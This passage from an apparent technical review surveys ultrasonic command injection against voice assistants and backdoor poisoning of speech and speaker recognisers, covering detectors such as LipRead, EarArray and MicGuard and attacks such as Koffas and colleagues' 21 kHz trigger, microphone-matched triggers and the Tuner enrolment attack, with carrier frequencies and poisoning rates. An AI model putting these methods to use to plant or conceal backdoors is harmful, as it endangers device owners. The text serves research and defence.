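Most phones already in use will never get a new microphone, so Roy and colleagues looked for a test that software could run on the recording. They started with the part of the distortion term m² that falls under 50 Hz, below the frequencies of the voice.

They tried measuring the energy in that band but gave it up because fans, air conditioners and wind also produce low-frequency sound, and an attacker can lower the power until the trace is too small to notice. Another idea was to solve the square-law equation for the original speech and check whether it gave the same transcript as the recording. That test was useless because removing the distortion from a command that a recogniser already understands leaves a cleaner copy of the same command.

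Their final detector, LipRead, combines three measurements:

- It measures the power below 50 Hz.
- It checks whether the power below about 20 Hz rises and falls with the speaker's voice. Software tracks the fundamental frequency of the voice, discards the moments when it is weak, and computes the correlation between the two power curves. A fan doesn't get louder when someone stresses a syllable, but the distortion does.
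- It compares the positive and negative peaks of the waveform. Since m² is never negative, it pushes the peaks upwards, while ordinary speech is roughly balanced.

The combination is hard to evade because adding low-frequency noise breaks the correlation but raises the power, while lowering the power leaves the correlation in place. Roy and colleagues tried to evade detection 4,000 times, 3,500 with random noise and 500 with more careful distortions, keeping only signals that the voice assistant still understood. Some came close to the 450 genuine words used for comparison, so they added the peak measurement.

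They recorded 12 hours of audio on Samsung phones and separate microphone chips, 5 of people speaking and 7 of ultrasonic attacks. The detector caught 98% of the attacks (its recall), and 97% of its alarms were real attacks (its precision). Precision depends on the proportion of attacks in the test, and this test contained more attack audio than genuine speech. If the numbers of commands were in the same proportion as the hours, the detector rejected about 4% of the genuine commands, or nearly one a day for someone who gives an assistant 20 commands a day.

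Background noise made little difference to detection. The group played 130 household sounds at up to 80 dB over speech at 65 dB, and recall stayed close to 100%, with slightly more false alarms at the loudest levels.

Zhang and colleagues later reported in *EarArray* that the peak measurement worked on a Galaxy S6 edge+ but not on an iPhone 4s or iPhone SE, because the distortion differs between microphones. They also cited He and colleagues' finding that an attacker can conceal all three features. Roy and colleagues had not proved that the traces were impossible to remove.

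An attacker who uses tones as a trigger may have nothing to conceal. Steady tones at 25 and 26 kHz leave only a 1 kHz tone in the recording, and nothing below 50 Hz except briefly when they start and stop. The low-frequency power can't match the loudness of a voice, because there is no voice. The positive and negative peaks of the 1 kHz tone are also equal.

Modulating a single carrier leaves a little more evidence. With the 1 kHz tone at depth 0.5 from the previous section, the positive peaks are about 1.3 times as high as the negative ones. The rest of the distortion is at 2 kHz, which LipRead doesn't use. Roy and colleagues say that their detector works only for voice, and that finding a trace common to all converted signals remains an open problem.

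### Comparing several microphones

EarArray detects injected ultrasound from how it travels through air rather than from the distortion it causes inside the microphone. Low-frequency sound has a wavelength larger than a smart speaker, so it bends around the device and reaches every side at nearly the same strength. Ultrasound has too short a wavelength to do this, so the microphones on the far side receive a weaker signal. Air also absorbs ultrasound faster, which widens the difference between near and far microphones.

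Each microphone converts the ultrasound that reaches it into ordinary low-frequency sound. Because the ultrasound is stronger at some microphones than at others, the recordings also differ in strength, in a pattern that a real voice wouldn't produce.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by playing a 500 Hz tone to five microphones mounted on a cylinder, both as audible sound and on a 25 kHz carrier. At 30 cm, their measure of unevenness across the five recordings was 0.17 to 0.5 for the audible tone and 0.65 to 1 for the ultrasonic one. At distances up to 180 cm the two ranges overlapped slightly, so a single fixed threshold would have misclassified some recordings.

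The finished detector uses three features: the difference between the strongest and weakest microphone signals, the standard deviation across all the microphones, and the similarity between the spectra of the two that differ most. A support vector machine, a simple trained classifier, uses these to decide whether a command is an attack. The group trained and tested the detector on five spoken commands from 25 volunteers and a speech synthesiser, with carriers at 25, 32 and 40 kHz. Accuracy was about 99%. For each command, the detector caught 98.4% to 100% of attacks and accepted 98.4% to 100% of genuine recordings. Street-level noise caused a few more missed attacks but no more false alarms.

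An attacker can weaken the effect by sending ultrasound from both sides of the device. EarArray caught 85.7% of attacks when two sources were at equal distances on opposite sides. Roy and colleagues had earlier tried a similar test that compared the loudness at microphones about 7 cm apart. It was reliable against one beam, but they dropped it because two beams from opposite sides made an attack look like an ordinary voice with echoes.

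The results come from custom hardware, because apps on commercial phones can't record from every microphone separately. The main prototype had four microphones around its side and one on top. Smart speakers at the time had all their microphones on top, where the body of the device blocks less of the sound. A phone-sized prototype with three microphones still reached at least 96.8%. The group says a maker could add the method as software to any device with three or more microphones, but the Google Home and some phones in its survey had only two. *Robust Detection of Machine-induced Audio Attacks in Intelligent Audio Systems* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2021) also used a microphone array, but to detect replayed and synthesised speech as well as inaudible commands.

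The 500 Hz test shows that the physical effect EarArray measures doesn't depend on speech. But the classifier discards everything outside 50 Hz to 2 kHz before comparing the microphones, so it would ignore a trigger at 3 kHz. A trigger below 2 kHz should stand out if the attacker plays it on its own, although the group trained the classifier only on commands.

### Learning what normal recordings look like

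Detectors trained on examples of attacks have trouble with new devices because each microphone distorts sound differently. Several groups so trained detectors on ordinary audio instead and treated anything unusual as a possible attack.

Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues made an early attempt at detection in 2020. The "BackDoor" in their title refers to Roy and colleagues' ultrasonic channel. Kokalj-Filipovic's team played recordings aloud and also through ultrasonic transducers at 40 kHz, recorded both from 20 cm away, and trained small networks on the audible versions. One network learned to tell the words "wow" and "stop" apart, and another learned to tell male from female speakers using 30 clips of 7 to 12 seconds.

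These networks were less accurate on the ultrasonic versions. The paper proposes two warning signs: a low likelihood under a model that has learned to compress and rebuild normal recordings, and an output that splits the probability almost evenly between the two answers. Its plots show differences between audible and ultrasonic recordings, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Some of the difference may be due to the loudspeaker, since the audible clips came from a different one. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the network they had pre-trained to resist such changes sometimes did worse than the ordinary one.

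*Learning Normality is Enough* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea much further with a system called NormDetect. It reduces a recording's spectrum to a short numerical summary, replaces the summary with the most similar entries from a stored set learned from normal audio, and rebuilds the spectrum from those entries. It rebuilds normal speech almost exactly. A recording injected by ultrasound contains patterns missing from the stored set, so the rebuilt spectrum differs more from the original, and NormDetect treats a large difference as a sign of attack.

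The group tested NormDetect on 383,320 samples from 24 devices. The average AUC was 99.48%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher error than a randomly chosen genuine recording. The equal error rate was 2.23%, which is the share of attacks missed and the share of genuine commands rejected at the threshold where these rates are equal.

*MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combines this approach with a direct search for the carrier. A phone's low-pass filter cuts off gradually as frequency rises, so part of a strong carrier can get through. At a sampling rate of 48 kHz, aliasing then moves a 32 kHz carrier to 16 kHz, where it appears on a spectrogram as a flat line running through the whole recording. Liu and colleagues found such lines in recordings from an iPhone XR and two voice recorders, but not from every device they attacked. MicGuard first looks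 for a line like this and rejects the recording if it finds one.

Recordings without a line go to a second stage, which measures how disordered the sound is in small patches of the spectrogram. In the group's preliminary measurements, the average disorder score was 0.08 for untouched audio and between 0.36 and 0.61 for audio injected by ultrasound, laser or radio waves. Liu and colleagues trained this stage on 2,438 clips of read English, none from the devices they meant to protect. They tested the system on 31,844 genuine recordings from 20 people and 333,655 injected ones, across 16 devices. The AUC was about 98% or higher on nearly all the devices.

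Their false-positive rate is the share of attacks that the system accepts, whereas most papers would use the term for the share of genuine commands that it rejects. The rate was at most 0.22% for ultrasound, at distances from 0 to 60 cm and angles up to 45 degrees. With an AUC of 98%, the share of genuine commands rejected at that setting could be much higher.

None of these systems needs the injected signal to contain speech. MicGuard's carrier check ignores the content, but it must run before any conversion to a 16 kHz sampling rate, which would erase the carrier's spectral line. The MicGuard tests injected artificial noises as well as commands, and those noises are closer to a backdoor trigger than anything in the LipRead tests. A detector trained on normal speech should flag a steady 1 kHz tone as abnormal, perhaps more strongly than a hidden command. It may also flag a microwave oven's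 beep, since a model trained only on people reading aloud has no basis for classing the beep as harmless.

### A trigger underneath a real voice

In most of these tests, each recording is either entirely genuine or entirely injected. An attacker targeting a backdoored speaker recogniser can speak normally while playing the trigger, so the recording is mostly a real voice.

Mixing a trigger with a real voice weakens any detector that averages over the recording. If the voice reaches every microphone at the same strength, and a trigger with a tenth of its power reaches only the front one, the front microphone records 10% more power than the rear one. That is a difference of about 0.4 dB, which small mismatches between the microphones could hide. LipRead would have a similar problem, because most of the peaks it compares would belong to the real voice. A detector could instead compare the microphones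 separately in each narrow frequency band, or look only at the pauses between words, where no speech masks a tone.

MicGuard's second stage is better suited to small triggers because it scores each patch of the spectrogram separately. A trigger that fills a few patches can look unusual even if the rest of the recording is normal. MicGuard was tested with complete injected recordings, and those tests don't show how small a trigger it would catch.

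Microphone checks also don't help against poisoned training clips. The attacker can add the tone to those files in software, which leaves no ultrasonic carrier or uneven microphone levels to detect. Only defences that inspect the training data or the finished model can counter the poisoning.

### Phones already in use

Liu and colleagues' tests of MicGuard included two phones released in 2022, the iPhone 14 and the Redmi K50. On these phones, the detector's AUC was between 98.1% and 99.4% for ultrasonic attacks at three power levels, made from 15 cm away in a quiet office. Both phones' microphones were therefore still converting ultrasound five years after the first demonstrations. The recordings don't show whether Siri or Google Assistant would have obeyed the commands, because a phone maker could add a software check after the microphone.

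False alarms are a reason for makers to hesitate before adding such a check. At NormDetect's equal error rate, someone who gives 20 commands a day would have about three genuine ones refused each week. If one command in 10,000 were an attack, the detector would probably catch it, but it would also raise about 223 false alarms on the other 9,999. A maker can set the detector to flag fewer commands and miss more attacks, or ask for confirmation only before risky actions such as unlocking a door.

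Device owners can do little in the meantime. Chen, one of the researchers behind the near-ultrasound attack through ordinary loudspeakers, recommends earphones because their sound is too quiet to reach the microphone. Earphones stop a website or video from using the device's own loudspeaker, but they don't protect against ultrasound from another source in the room.

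## The first ultrasonic trigger in a speech recogniser, 2021 to 2022

Koffas and colleagues released *Can You Hear It?* as a preprint in July 2021 and presented the final version at a workshop in May 2022. They believed they were the first to try an inaudible trigger on a speech recogniser. Their trigger is a plain 21 kHz tone in a file sampled at 44.1 kHz. An attacker can use such a tone without relying on a microphone's nonlinearity if the recogniser processes audio that still contains ultrasound. Koffas and colleagues deliberately left out nonlinear demodulation to show a risk that high sampling rates create by themselves.

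In the threat model, the attacker can slip a small number of altered clips into the training data but knows nothing about the network or how the victim trains it. This covers crowdsourced collections, where volunteers both record and check the clips, and companies that train models for a fee and could poison the data themselves.

### The tone, the clips and the networks

The speech came from Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second clips of single words, recorded by thousands of people. Koffas and colleagues ran their experiments on the ten-word version described earlier and again on all thirty words. The thirty-word version had 58,252 clips, and its target word was "on" instead of "off". To make a trigger, they generated one second of the tone, kept the stretch they wanted, set the rest to zero and added the result to a spoken clip. The stretch lasted from 20 ms to the full second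 and came at the beginning, middle or end of the clip. They also tried splitting it into five equal pulses spread across the clip, so that a 20 ms trigger became five pulses of 4 ms.

They trained three networks. Two were convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the grid of features to detect local patterns. The smaller had 284,778 adjustable parameters and the larger 5,975,882. The third was an LSTM, which processes the frames in sequence and keeps a memory of earlier ones. It had 180,569 parameters and an attention layer, which weights each frame's contribution to the final decision. Training starts from random values, so results can vary, and they ran each experiment 15 times to account for this.

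In a first trial with a single 20 ms pulse in the middle of the clip, 200 poisoned clips were enough to bring both convolutional networks close to the maximum attack success rate. At that level every variant of the trigger would have looked equally good. They therefore poisoned at most 80 clips in the main tests of these two networks, which is 0.59% of the training data for ten words and 0.21% for thirty. The LSTM needed more, and they went up to 160. These are the attack success rates for the shortest trigger in its five-pulse form, on ten words:

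| Poisoned clips | Small convolutional | Large convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 74.19% | 80.16% | not reported |
| 40 | 93.90% | 90.36% | 11.65% |
| 60 | 97.12% | 97.37% | not reported |
| 80 | 98.43% | 99.13% | 30.74% |
| 120 | not reported | not reported | 60.79% |
| 160 | not reported | not reported | 65.94% |

Twenty clips are about one in 680. The LSTM's 11.65% at 40 clips is barely above the 9 or 10% expected from a recogniser with no backdoor, so it means almost nothing.

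Longer triggers did better still. A tone lasting the whole second, with 80 poisoned clips, reached 99.81% attack success on the small convolutional network with ten words and 98.94% with thirty. Koffas and colleagues describe success as rising linearly with duration, but that can only hold for short triggers, since five pulses totalling 20 ms already reach 98.43% and leave very little room for improvement. They recommend the full second because an attacker has no reason to shorten a trigger that people can't hear.

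### Why five short pulses beat one

With frames of 25 ms starting every 10 ms, the last frame that fits into a one-second clip starts at 970 ms, which makes 98 frames. (Koffas and colleagues give 100, because they divide the length of the clip by the step. The two extra frames make no difference here.)

A single 20 ms pulse starting at 500 ms overlaps the four frames that start after 475 ms and before 520 ms, at 480, 490, 500 and 510 ms. If the pulse starts at 503 ms, it also overlaps the frame starting at 520 ms. One pulse therefore overlaps four or five of the 98 frames.

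By the same count, a 4 ms pulse touches two or three frames, so five of them spread over the clip touch 10 to 15. The total length of tone is the same, but it appears in about three times as many frames.

However, each of those frames contains less of the tone, at most 4 ms in 25, or 16%. This matters little because the front end takes logarithms. If a frame full of tone raised the energy in the top mel band by a factor of a million, a frame with 16% as much tone would raise it by a factor of 160,000. The natural logarithms of these factors are 13.8 and 12.0, and a network that can detect the first change can almost certainly detect the second.

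The results fit this account fairly well. Splitting the trigger helped the small convolutional network and the LSTM considerably. It helped the large network only when the trigger lasted 20 ms, presumably because that network learned longer triggers so easily that there was no room for improvement.

Position mattered only for short triggers. The middle of the clip was worst for the small network, the beginning was slightly better than the rest for the large one, and the end was best for the LSTM. Koffas and colleagues suggest that a trigger works better where it doesn't overlap with speech. Speech can interfere with a tone so far above it because they used MFCCs. In a log-mel spectrogram the tone has the top row to itself, so speech would hardly affect it, but the cosine transform that produces MFCCs mixes all 40 bands into every coefficient. A jump in the top band raises the first coefficient,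 lowers the second, raises the third and so on, with the changes shrinking towards the highest coefficients. This zigzag is the same whatever the word is, which makes it a good trigger, but during a vowel the network has to detect it among the much more variable pattern that the voice makes in the same coefficients.

### The network that was harder to backdoor

Koffas and colleagues offer two explanations for the LSTM's resistance. In the preprint they suggest that the effect of a short trigger fades as the network works through the sequence. In the published version they point to the attention layer. They plotted its weights for a poisoned clip in a model trained with 200 poisoned clips, and saw that the trigger got no special weight. They did not test the two explanations separately. The fading explanation also has a problem, because the LSTM's layers went through each clip in both directions,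 which should favour both ends over the middle rather than the end in particular.

The LSTM also trained for far fewer passes through the data on ten words, about 71 against 221 for the small convolutional network, so it saw each poisoned clip less often. That probably isn't the main reason, because on thirty words the large convolutional network trained for only about 102 passes and still learned the backdoor easily.

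Later work makes it doubtful that LSTMs are resistant in general. In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a 100 ms ultrasonic trigger on a different LSTM. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 98.61%. Their trigger was longer and they poisoned more clips, so the two results don't conflict. An LSTM seems to need a longer trigger, more poisoned clips, or both, but 1% is still a small share of a training set.

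The backdoor barely changed the LSTM's clean accuracy. With 160 poisoned clips, accuracy fell from 91.27% to 90.72% on ten words and rose from 91.45% to 91.77% on thirty. Both changes are within the normal variation between runs of an unpoisoned network.

### The phone test

All the figures so far come from digital tests. For the over-the-air test, Koffas and colleagues took an example app that recognises ten words, changed its front end to compute MFCCs, and installed the small convolutional network. They had backdoored the network using their strongest configuration, a one-second trigger and 80 poisoned clips. The app ran on a Huawei P9 Lite, listened in one-second clips and displayed any word the network gave a probability of at least 50%. They played the tone from a laptop and from cheap home cinema speakers, with the phone right next to the source and then 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m away, 15 times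 in each setting.

They tested the trigger first in silence, then while someone said the nine words other than the target. It worked in silence, but when a person spoke at a normal level, the tone was too weak to overcome the voice. They add that success improved when the speaker was quiet or the phone wasn't close to the speaker's mouth. With the laptop as the source, the success rate was high only at 0 m. With the home cinema speakers, it was above 80% at distances up to 1 m, and the trigger still worked at 1.5 m, but less often.

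With 15 attempts, "above 80%" means at least 13 successes, and 13 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 60%. The paper also does not report how often the app displayed "off" in a silent room without the tone. A network that can output only ten words has to spread its probability over those ten even when nobody has spoken, so the app might display "off" anyway.

The more important limitation is how little the attacker gains. In the digital tests, the trigger made the model output "off" when somebody said "stop". This failed on the phone, where the trigger only made the model output "off" when nobody was speaking. That could still be a nuisance on a device that obeys the word, but Zhang and colleagues could do much more in 2017 with inaudible commands, which could contain any words the attacker chose.

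Three things probably worked against the tone. Ordinary loudspeakers are weak at 21 kHz. The tone in the poisoned files was also much stronger than the one the phone picked up, by roughly 30 dB even at 0 m if the spectrum app's readings are relative to full scale. And a person talking into a microphone puts some energy into the upper bands, especially with consonants like "s", which was absent from the training data. Koffas and colleagues conclude that an attacker with stronger equipment could do better. That is likely, but they didn't test it, and a 21 kHz tone, like the carriers of 2017, can only be made so loud before it becomes audible.

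### Below 42 kHz the trigger disappears

Recording a 21 kHz tone at its true frequency requires a sampling rate above 42 kHz. At a lower rate, a proper anti-aliasing filter removes the tone, so it cannot trigger the backdoor. Without a filter, aliasing moves the tone to a lower frequency, equal to the difference between 21 kHz and the nearest multiple of the sampling rate.

| Sampling rate | Highest frequency it can hold | An unfiltered 21 kHz tone appears at |
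|---|---|---|
| 8 kHz | 4 kHz | 3 kHz |
| 16 kHz | 8 kHz | 5 kHz |
| 24 kHz | 12 kHz | 3 kHz |
| 32 kHz | 16 kHz | 11 kHz |
| 44.1 kHz | 22.05 kHz | 21 kHz |
| 48 kHz | 24 kHz | 21 kHz |

Anyone playing back an unfiltered 16 kHz file would hear a whistle at 5 kHz. The whistle would trigger the backdoor only if the poisoned training clips had gone through the same faulty conversion. Otherwise, the network would have learned to respond to a change in the top frequency band, not to a tone in the middle of the speech range.

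Good conversion software always filters a recording before lowering its sample rate, but a script that keeps every third sample of a 48 kHz recording does not. Hardware filters can also leak. The flat lines that Liu and colleagues found in iPhone XR recordings were aliased carriers. If such a fault affected both the training clips and the deployed microphone, a 21 kHz trigger would work on a 16 kHz recogniser. People in the room would not hear it, though it would be plainly audible in the file. Nobody seems to have tested this.

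Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that if the victim uses a sampling rate below 42 kHz, the attacker would have to alter the entire training set, which requires far more access than a contributor of a few clips has. Their own experiment relied on such a change, because Speech Commands is a 16 kHz collection and they raised the sampling rate of every file in it before adding the tone. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a victim has already chosen to train at 44.1 kHz. If someone uploads poisoned 44.1 kHz clips to an ordinary 16 kHz dataset, the maintainers' conversion will remove the trigger and leave a handful of mislabelled words.

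The central question is how many recognisers keep the upper band, and there is little evidence on it. In a preprint, Koffas and colleagues conceded that the required sampling rate could be unrealistic for some applications. They were more confident in the published version because Google's and Microsoft's documentation in April 2022 allowed such rates. They also mentioned music classification, where high rates are normal.

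But a service that accepts a 44.1 kHz file may convert it to 16 kHz on arrival and use only part of the original audio, and the customer would see no difference. OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used open recogniser, converts every input this way. Even a model that runs at 44.1 kHz can ignore the tone if its mel bands stop at 8 kHz, a common setting for speech. Koffas and colleagues did not test their trigger on a commercial service, and documentation from 2022 is weak evidence of what services do with the upper band in 2026. Most speech recognisers probably discard it, and the exceptions are probably mainly systems built for general audio or music.

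The paper acknowledges that a low-pass filter is the obvious defence. It objects that a software filter takes computing time some devices can't spare, and that a hardware filter would harm applications that need the high frequencies. Neither objection carries much weight for a speech recogniser, which runs faster at a lower sampling rate and loses very little by it.

### Learning from an empty band

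Converting the clips from 16 to 44.1 kHz added no new sound, so they still contained nothing above 8 kHz except faint rounding noise. If the 40 mel bands cover the range from 0 to 22.05 kHz evenly, ten of them lie entirely above 8 kHz. In that case, a quarter of the network's input was practically the same silence in every clean clip but included a strong tone in the poisoned ones.

This probably made the backdoor easier to learn, because the change in the top band was as large as it could be and no clean clip contained anything like it. The abrupt starts and stops of the pulses may also have helped. A tone that begins suddenly spreads a little energy over a wide range of frequencies, and even a little energy stands out in the nine other empty bands. Short pulses may work well partly because they add more starts and stops. When Koffas and colleagues played poisoned files very loudly, they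 sometimes heard this spread of energy as a faint click at the start of the trigger. They still count the trigger as practically inaudible, which seems reasonable, though an auditor could look for the click in the audible band.

The trigger may still work on genuine wide-band recordings. Most of them contain very little at 21 kHz, so their top band is nearly empty too. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) provide the best evidence on this in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*. They used everyday sounds such as rain and birdsong as triggers and included a 21 kHz tone for comparison. They poisoned 5% of the data and ran each trigger for the whole clip.

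On a collection of recordings of people eating different foods, the tone reached an attack success rate of 99.79%. On Speech Commands it reached 14.58% with a convolutional network and 2.45% with an LSTM. Xin and colleagues attribute the low rates to the 16 kHz sampling rate of Speech Commands, which is too low to preserve the tone. Their description of the set-up reverses the sampling rates, giving 44.1 kHz for Speech Commands and 16 kHz for the eating sounds. This must be a mistake, because Speech Commands is sampled at 16 kHz and the results only make sense if the eating sounds had the higher rate.

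If so, those recordings probably had real content in their upper bands, because crunching spreads energy over a wide range of frequencies. The network learned the tone anyway, which is some evidence that the empty band made the attack easier for Koffas and colleagues but wasn't necessary. The test doesn't show how much the empty band helped, because 5% poisoning is more than eight times the highest rate in their main tests of the convolutional networks and could hide a large difference. A fair comparison would add the tone to speech recorded at 44.1 kHz, with 20 to 80 poisoned clips.

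On Speech Commands, the attack failed to create a backdoor and also lowered accuracy on clean audio. Once the tone had gone, the poisoned clips, 5% of the training data, were just recordings of various words wrongly labelled as the target. Clean accuracy fell from 92.82% to 90.88% with the convolutional network and from 92.94% to 89.54% with the LSTM, in both cases the lowest figure among the five triggers. A developer might notice the drop.

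### Later tests and a change of direction

Cai and colleagues, whose group included Koffas, tested the ultrasonic trigger on four networks, two of them based on transformers, the design behind most current speech recognisers. The attack success rate was between 97.13% and 99.33% on ten words and between 95.32% and 98.12% on thirty, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case. They used log-mel spectrograms, which fills one gap in the original work. The original experiments used only MFCCs, and the claim that other features would work as well was based on the lack of any obvious reason they would not.

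They describe their version of Speech Commands as 16 kHz audio, which can't contain an ultrasonic tone. They most likely raised the sampling rate, as in the original experiment. Ten listeners rated every triggered clip in a sample as natural, the same score they gave untouched recordings. If the tone had aliased down to a few kilohertz, the listeners would have heard it.

Cai and colleagues nevertheless criticise the ultrasonic trigger because, although people can't hear it, they can easily see it in a spectrogram and filter it out. They propose two replacements. One converts the timbre of the whole voice, which leaves no separate signal to remove. The other raises the pitch of the clip and inserts a short high-pitched signal at its loudest point. A filter may remove that signal, but the raised pitch also acts as a trigger. Without the signal, the attack success rate on ten words was still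 65.04%, down from 95.78%. The lead researcher of the original experiment co-authored this criticism a year later, which suggests that he no longer saw the plain tone as a serious long-term threat, at least against a victim who checks the spectrogram.

Later papers have used the trigger mainly as a baseline. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) lists it among the triggers that drastically alter one region of the spectrogram. In *SPBA* (2025), it is one of four added-noise triggers that together averaged less than 99% success and lowered clean accuracy by more than one percentage point, which is worse than Koffas and colleagues reported for most of their convolutional networks. Researchers tend to tune baselines less than their own new method, so these figures are weak evidence about the trigger itself.

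Papers disagree about whether people can hear the trigger. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, class it as a sine tone and say that listeners can often hear such triggers, which contradicts the listening test of Cai and colleagues. A possible explanation is that anyone who recreates the trigger in 16 kHz audio has to put the tone below 8 kHz, where people can hear it. If so, some published results for "the ultrasonic trigger" concern a different trigger, and readers should check the sampling rate before relying on them.

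By 2026 much of the research on audio backdoors had moved away from ultrasound. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) groups the 21 kHz tone with older triggers that embed a signal in the waveform, and contrasts these with triggers made from natural properties of speech or of the room, which an input filter can't remove. Researchers who stayed with ultrasound had to solve the sampling-rate problem. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) describes a later attack by Zheng and colleagues that put audible-band sounds in the training clips instead of ultrasound. These sounds match what a microphone records when ultrasound strikes it, so the trigger remains in audio sampled at 16 kHz.

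## Triggers delivered by ultrasound and recovered by the microphone, 2022 to 2024

Research on ultrasonic injection and research on poisoned recognisers developed separately at first. When Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues looked for ways to detect the "BackDoor" ultrasonic channel in 2020, they mentioned poisoning backdoors only to point out that these were unrelated to the channel.

Resampling to 16 kHz removes the 21 kHz tone of Koffas and colleagues, but not the low-frequency sound that a microphone recovers from ultrasound. An attacker can therefore poison the training clips with an audible sound, and later play ultrasound that produces the same sound inside the victim's microphone. In the simplest case, the clips contain a 1 kHz tone and the attacker plays tones of 25 and 26 kHz together.

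### Matching the poisoned clips to the microphone

A backdoored network responds to sounds close to the trigger it learned, but a microphone doesn't recover the sender's signal exactly. The squared term adds unwanted frequencies, and each device strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. If the attacker puts a clean version of a complicated trigger into the training clips, the recorded version may be too different to activate the backdoor.

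Zheng and colleagues addressed this problem in *The Silent Manipulator* (2023), an attack on speech recognisers. They fitted a transfer function, a formula that predicts what a microphone will record when a given ultrasonic signal reaches it. According to Li, Ze and colleagues (2023), in *Enrollment-stage Backdoor Attacks on Speaker Recognition Systems via Adversarial Ultrasound*, the attacker models the distortion, then inserts the distorted trigger into the training data so that the network learns the trigger as the microphone will later record it.

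With about 0.5% of the training data poisoned, Zheng and colleagues reached an attack success rate of nearly 100% in digital tests and over 85% on most of the microphones they tried. That poisoning rate is close to the maximum of 0.59% in Koffas and colleagues' main ten-word tests, so moving the trigger into the audible band doesn't seem to require many more poisoned clips. Errors in the prediction probably explain at least part of the lower success on real microphones. Not every microphone exceeded 85%, which fits the large differences between devices that Zhang and colleagues found in 2017.

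*Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which attacks an unpoisoned recogniser, gives a better idea of how much the prediction matters. Its system, Vrifle, sends an adversarial perturbation by ultrasound. Xinfeng Li of Zhejiang University led both this work and the work on enrolment.

The group first tried the standard method for audible sound: record a short click in a room and use the recording to predict how any other sound would arrive. This method assumes that the microphone's output is proportional to its input, but ultrasonic injection works only when it isn't. They then trained a small neural network to make the prediction. It worked while the phone and the source stayed in place, but moving them by 3 cm changed the recording so much that the network failed. The carrier also shakes the microphone's membrane continuously, which adds noise whose pattern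 depends on the position.

In the end they measured the noise and the frequency response separately, at many positions, and designed a perturbation that worked across all of them. To test how much this helped, they played ordinary commands from a loudspeaker while sending different versions of the perturbation, and made 120 recordings of each version. The recogniser produced the attacker's command in all 120 recordings with the full channel model, in 26 with a cruder model that simply removed everything above 3 kHz, and in none with no model.

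A backdoor trigger should tolerate more error than an adversarial perturbation, which exploits fine details of a trained network. A poisoner can put several variants of the trigger into the training clips so that the network learns them all. However, the attacker has to do this before knowing which microphone the victim will use. Vrifle's results suggest that the microphone could matter a lot. A perturbation made for a Xiaomi phone worked on a Google Pixel in 94.2% of attempts but on an iPhone 14 Pro in only 31.7%.

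Ultrasonic signals can be conspicuous in a recording. Vrifle got its name partly because its recovered perturbations sound like a rifle firing continuously, according to the project's demonstration page. Vrifle's designers could ignore this because nobody reviews the recording before the assistant acts on it. A poisoner has more reason to keep the trigger quiet, since a person may listen to the clips before training.

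### Why a replayed voice fails

Ultrasound would be more useful against speaker recognisers if an attacker could record a person's voice and silently replay it. Li, Ze and colleagues tried this with 30 sentences from each of six speakers. They played the sentences both aloud and by ultrasound, recorded them with two phones 30 cm away, and compared the recordings with the speakers' real voiceprints.

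The numbers in a voiceprint define a direction in a many-dimensional space, and recognisers compare two voiceprints by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. Across four recognisers, the audible replays had average similarities of 0.69 to 0.77, enough for all four to accept them. The ultrasonic replays averaged 0.24 to 0.32, and all four would have rejected them.

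The distortion matters more in speaker recognition than in speech recognition. A speech recogniser has to identify the same word from a child and an adult, so it learns to disregard pitch and other features that differ between speakers, which are the features a speaker recogniser needs. Li and colleagues found that ultrasonic injection noticeably changed the pitch contours of the voice, and earlier research had shown that changes in pitch make speaker recognition less accurate.

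Ultrasonic replay was also inconsistent. When the group repeated each playback three times with the equipment in the same place, the audible recordings were almost identical, but the ultrasonic ones varied noticeably. The group attributes this variation to the longer chain of equipment, in which a signal generator modulates the carrier and an amplifier boosts it before the transmitter emits the sound.

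Li and colleagues therefore stopped imitating the voice and used a small set of steady tones. These survive the microphone better because they form fewer pairs of frequencies that interfere with each other. The squared term makes an unwanted tone at the difference between the frequencies in each pair. A moment of speech with 40 harmonics contains 780 pairs, while five tones form only ten. The group also sent a single sideband, which removes the distortion at the sums of the frequencies, and adjusted the signal in advance for frequencies that the equipment and microphone weaken.

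### A voiceprint that matches two voices

Li and colleagues named their attack Tuner after the combination of tones. It developed from UltraBD, a 2022 attack by the same Zhejiang laboratory. Tuner poisons enrolment, when a user registers their voice, instead of training. Li and colleagues present this as a new kind of attack, but Deng, Chen and Xu had published an enrolment attack called FenceSitter in 2022. Unlike FenceSitter, Tuner is inaudible to the victim.

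While the victim reads sentences to the device, a hidden transmitter plays the tones on an ultrasonic carrier. The microphone records the voice and the tones together, and the system calculates a voiceprint from the mixture. Afterwards the system still recognises the victim, but it also accepts the tones alone, so the attacker can get in by playing them again.

The attacker needs a few secret recordings of the victim's voice, a system of the same kind to practise on, and a transmitter aimed at the device during enrolment, but no access to the training data or the network's internals. The timing is probably the hardest part to arrange, because most people register their voice only once per device. An attacker who poisons the training data doesn't have to be near the victim during enrolment.

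The search for suitable tones balances three aims. The voiceprint of the mixed voice and tones should be as close as possible to the victim's clean voiceprint, so that the owner notices nothing, and to the voiceprint of the tones alone, so that the attacker gets in. Finally, a penalty on the tones' total strength drives all but a few of them to zero. Li and colleagues ran the search over different sentences, starting times, speech volumes, distances and room echoes, since the attacker can't know in advance what the victim will say or when.

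One voiceprint can match both a person and a set of tones because recognisers have to allow for variation in a person's voice. ECAPA-TDNN, one of the recognisers tested, accepted any similarity above 0.688 on a collection of read English, meaning voiceprints less than about 46.5 degrees apart. Two unrelated voiceprints are about 90 degrees apart, so a voiceprint halfway between them is about 45 degrees from each, a similarity of about 0.707, and matches both.

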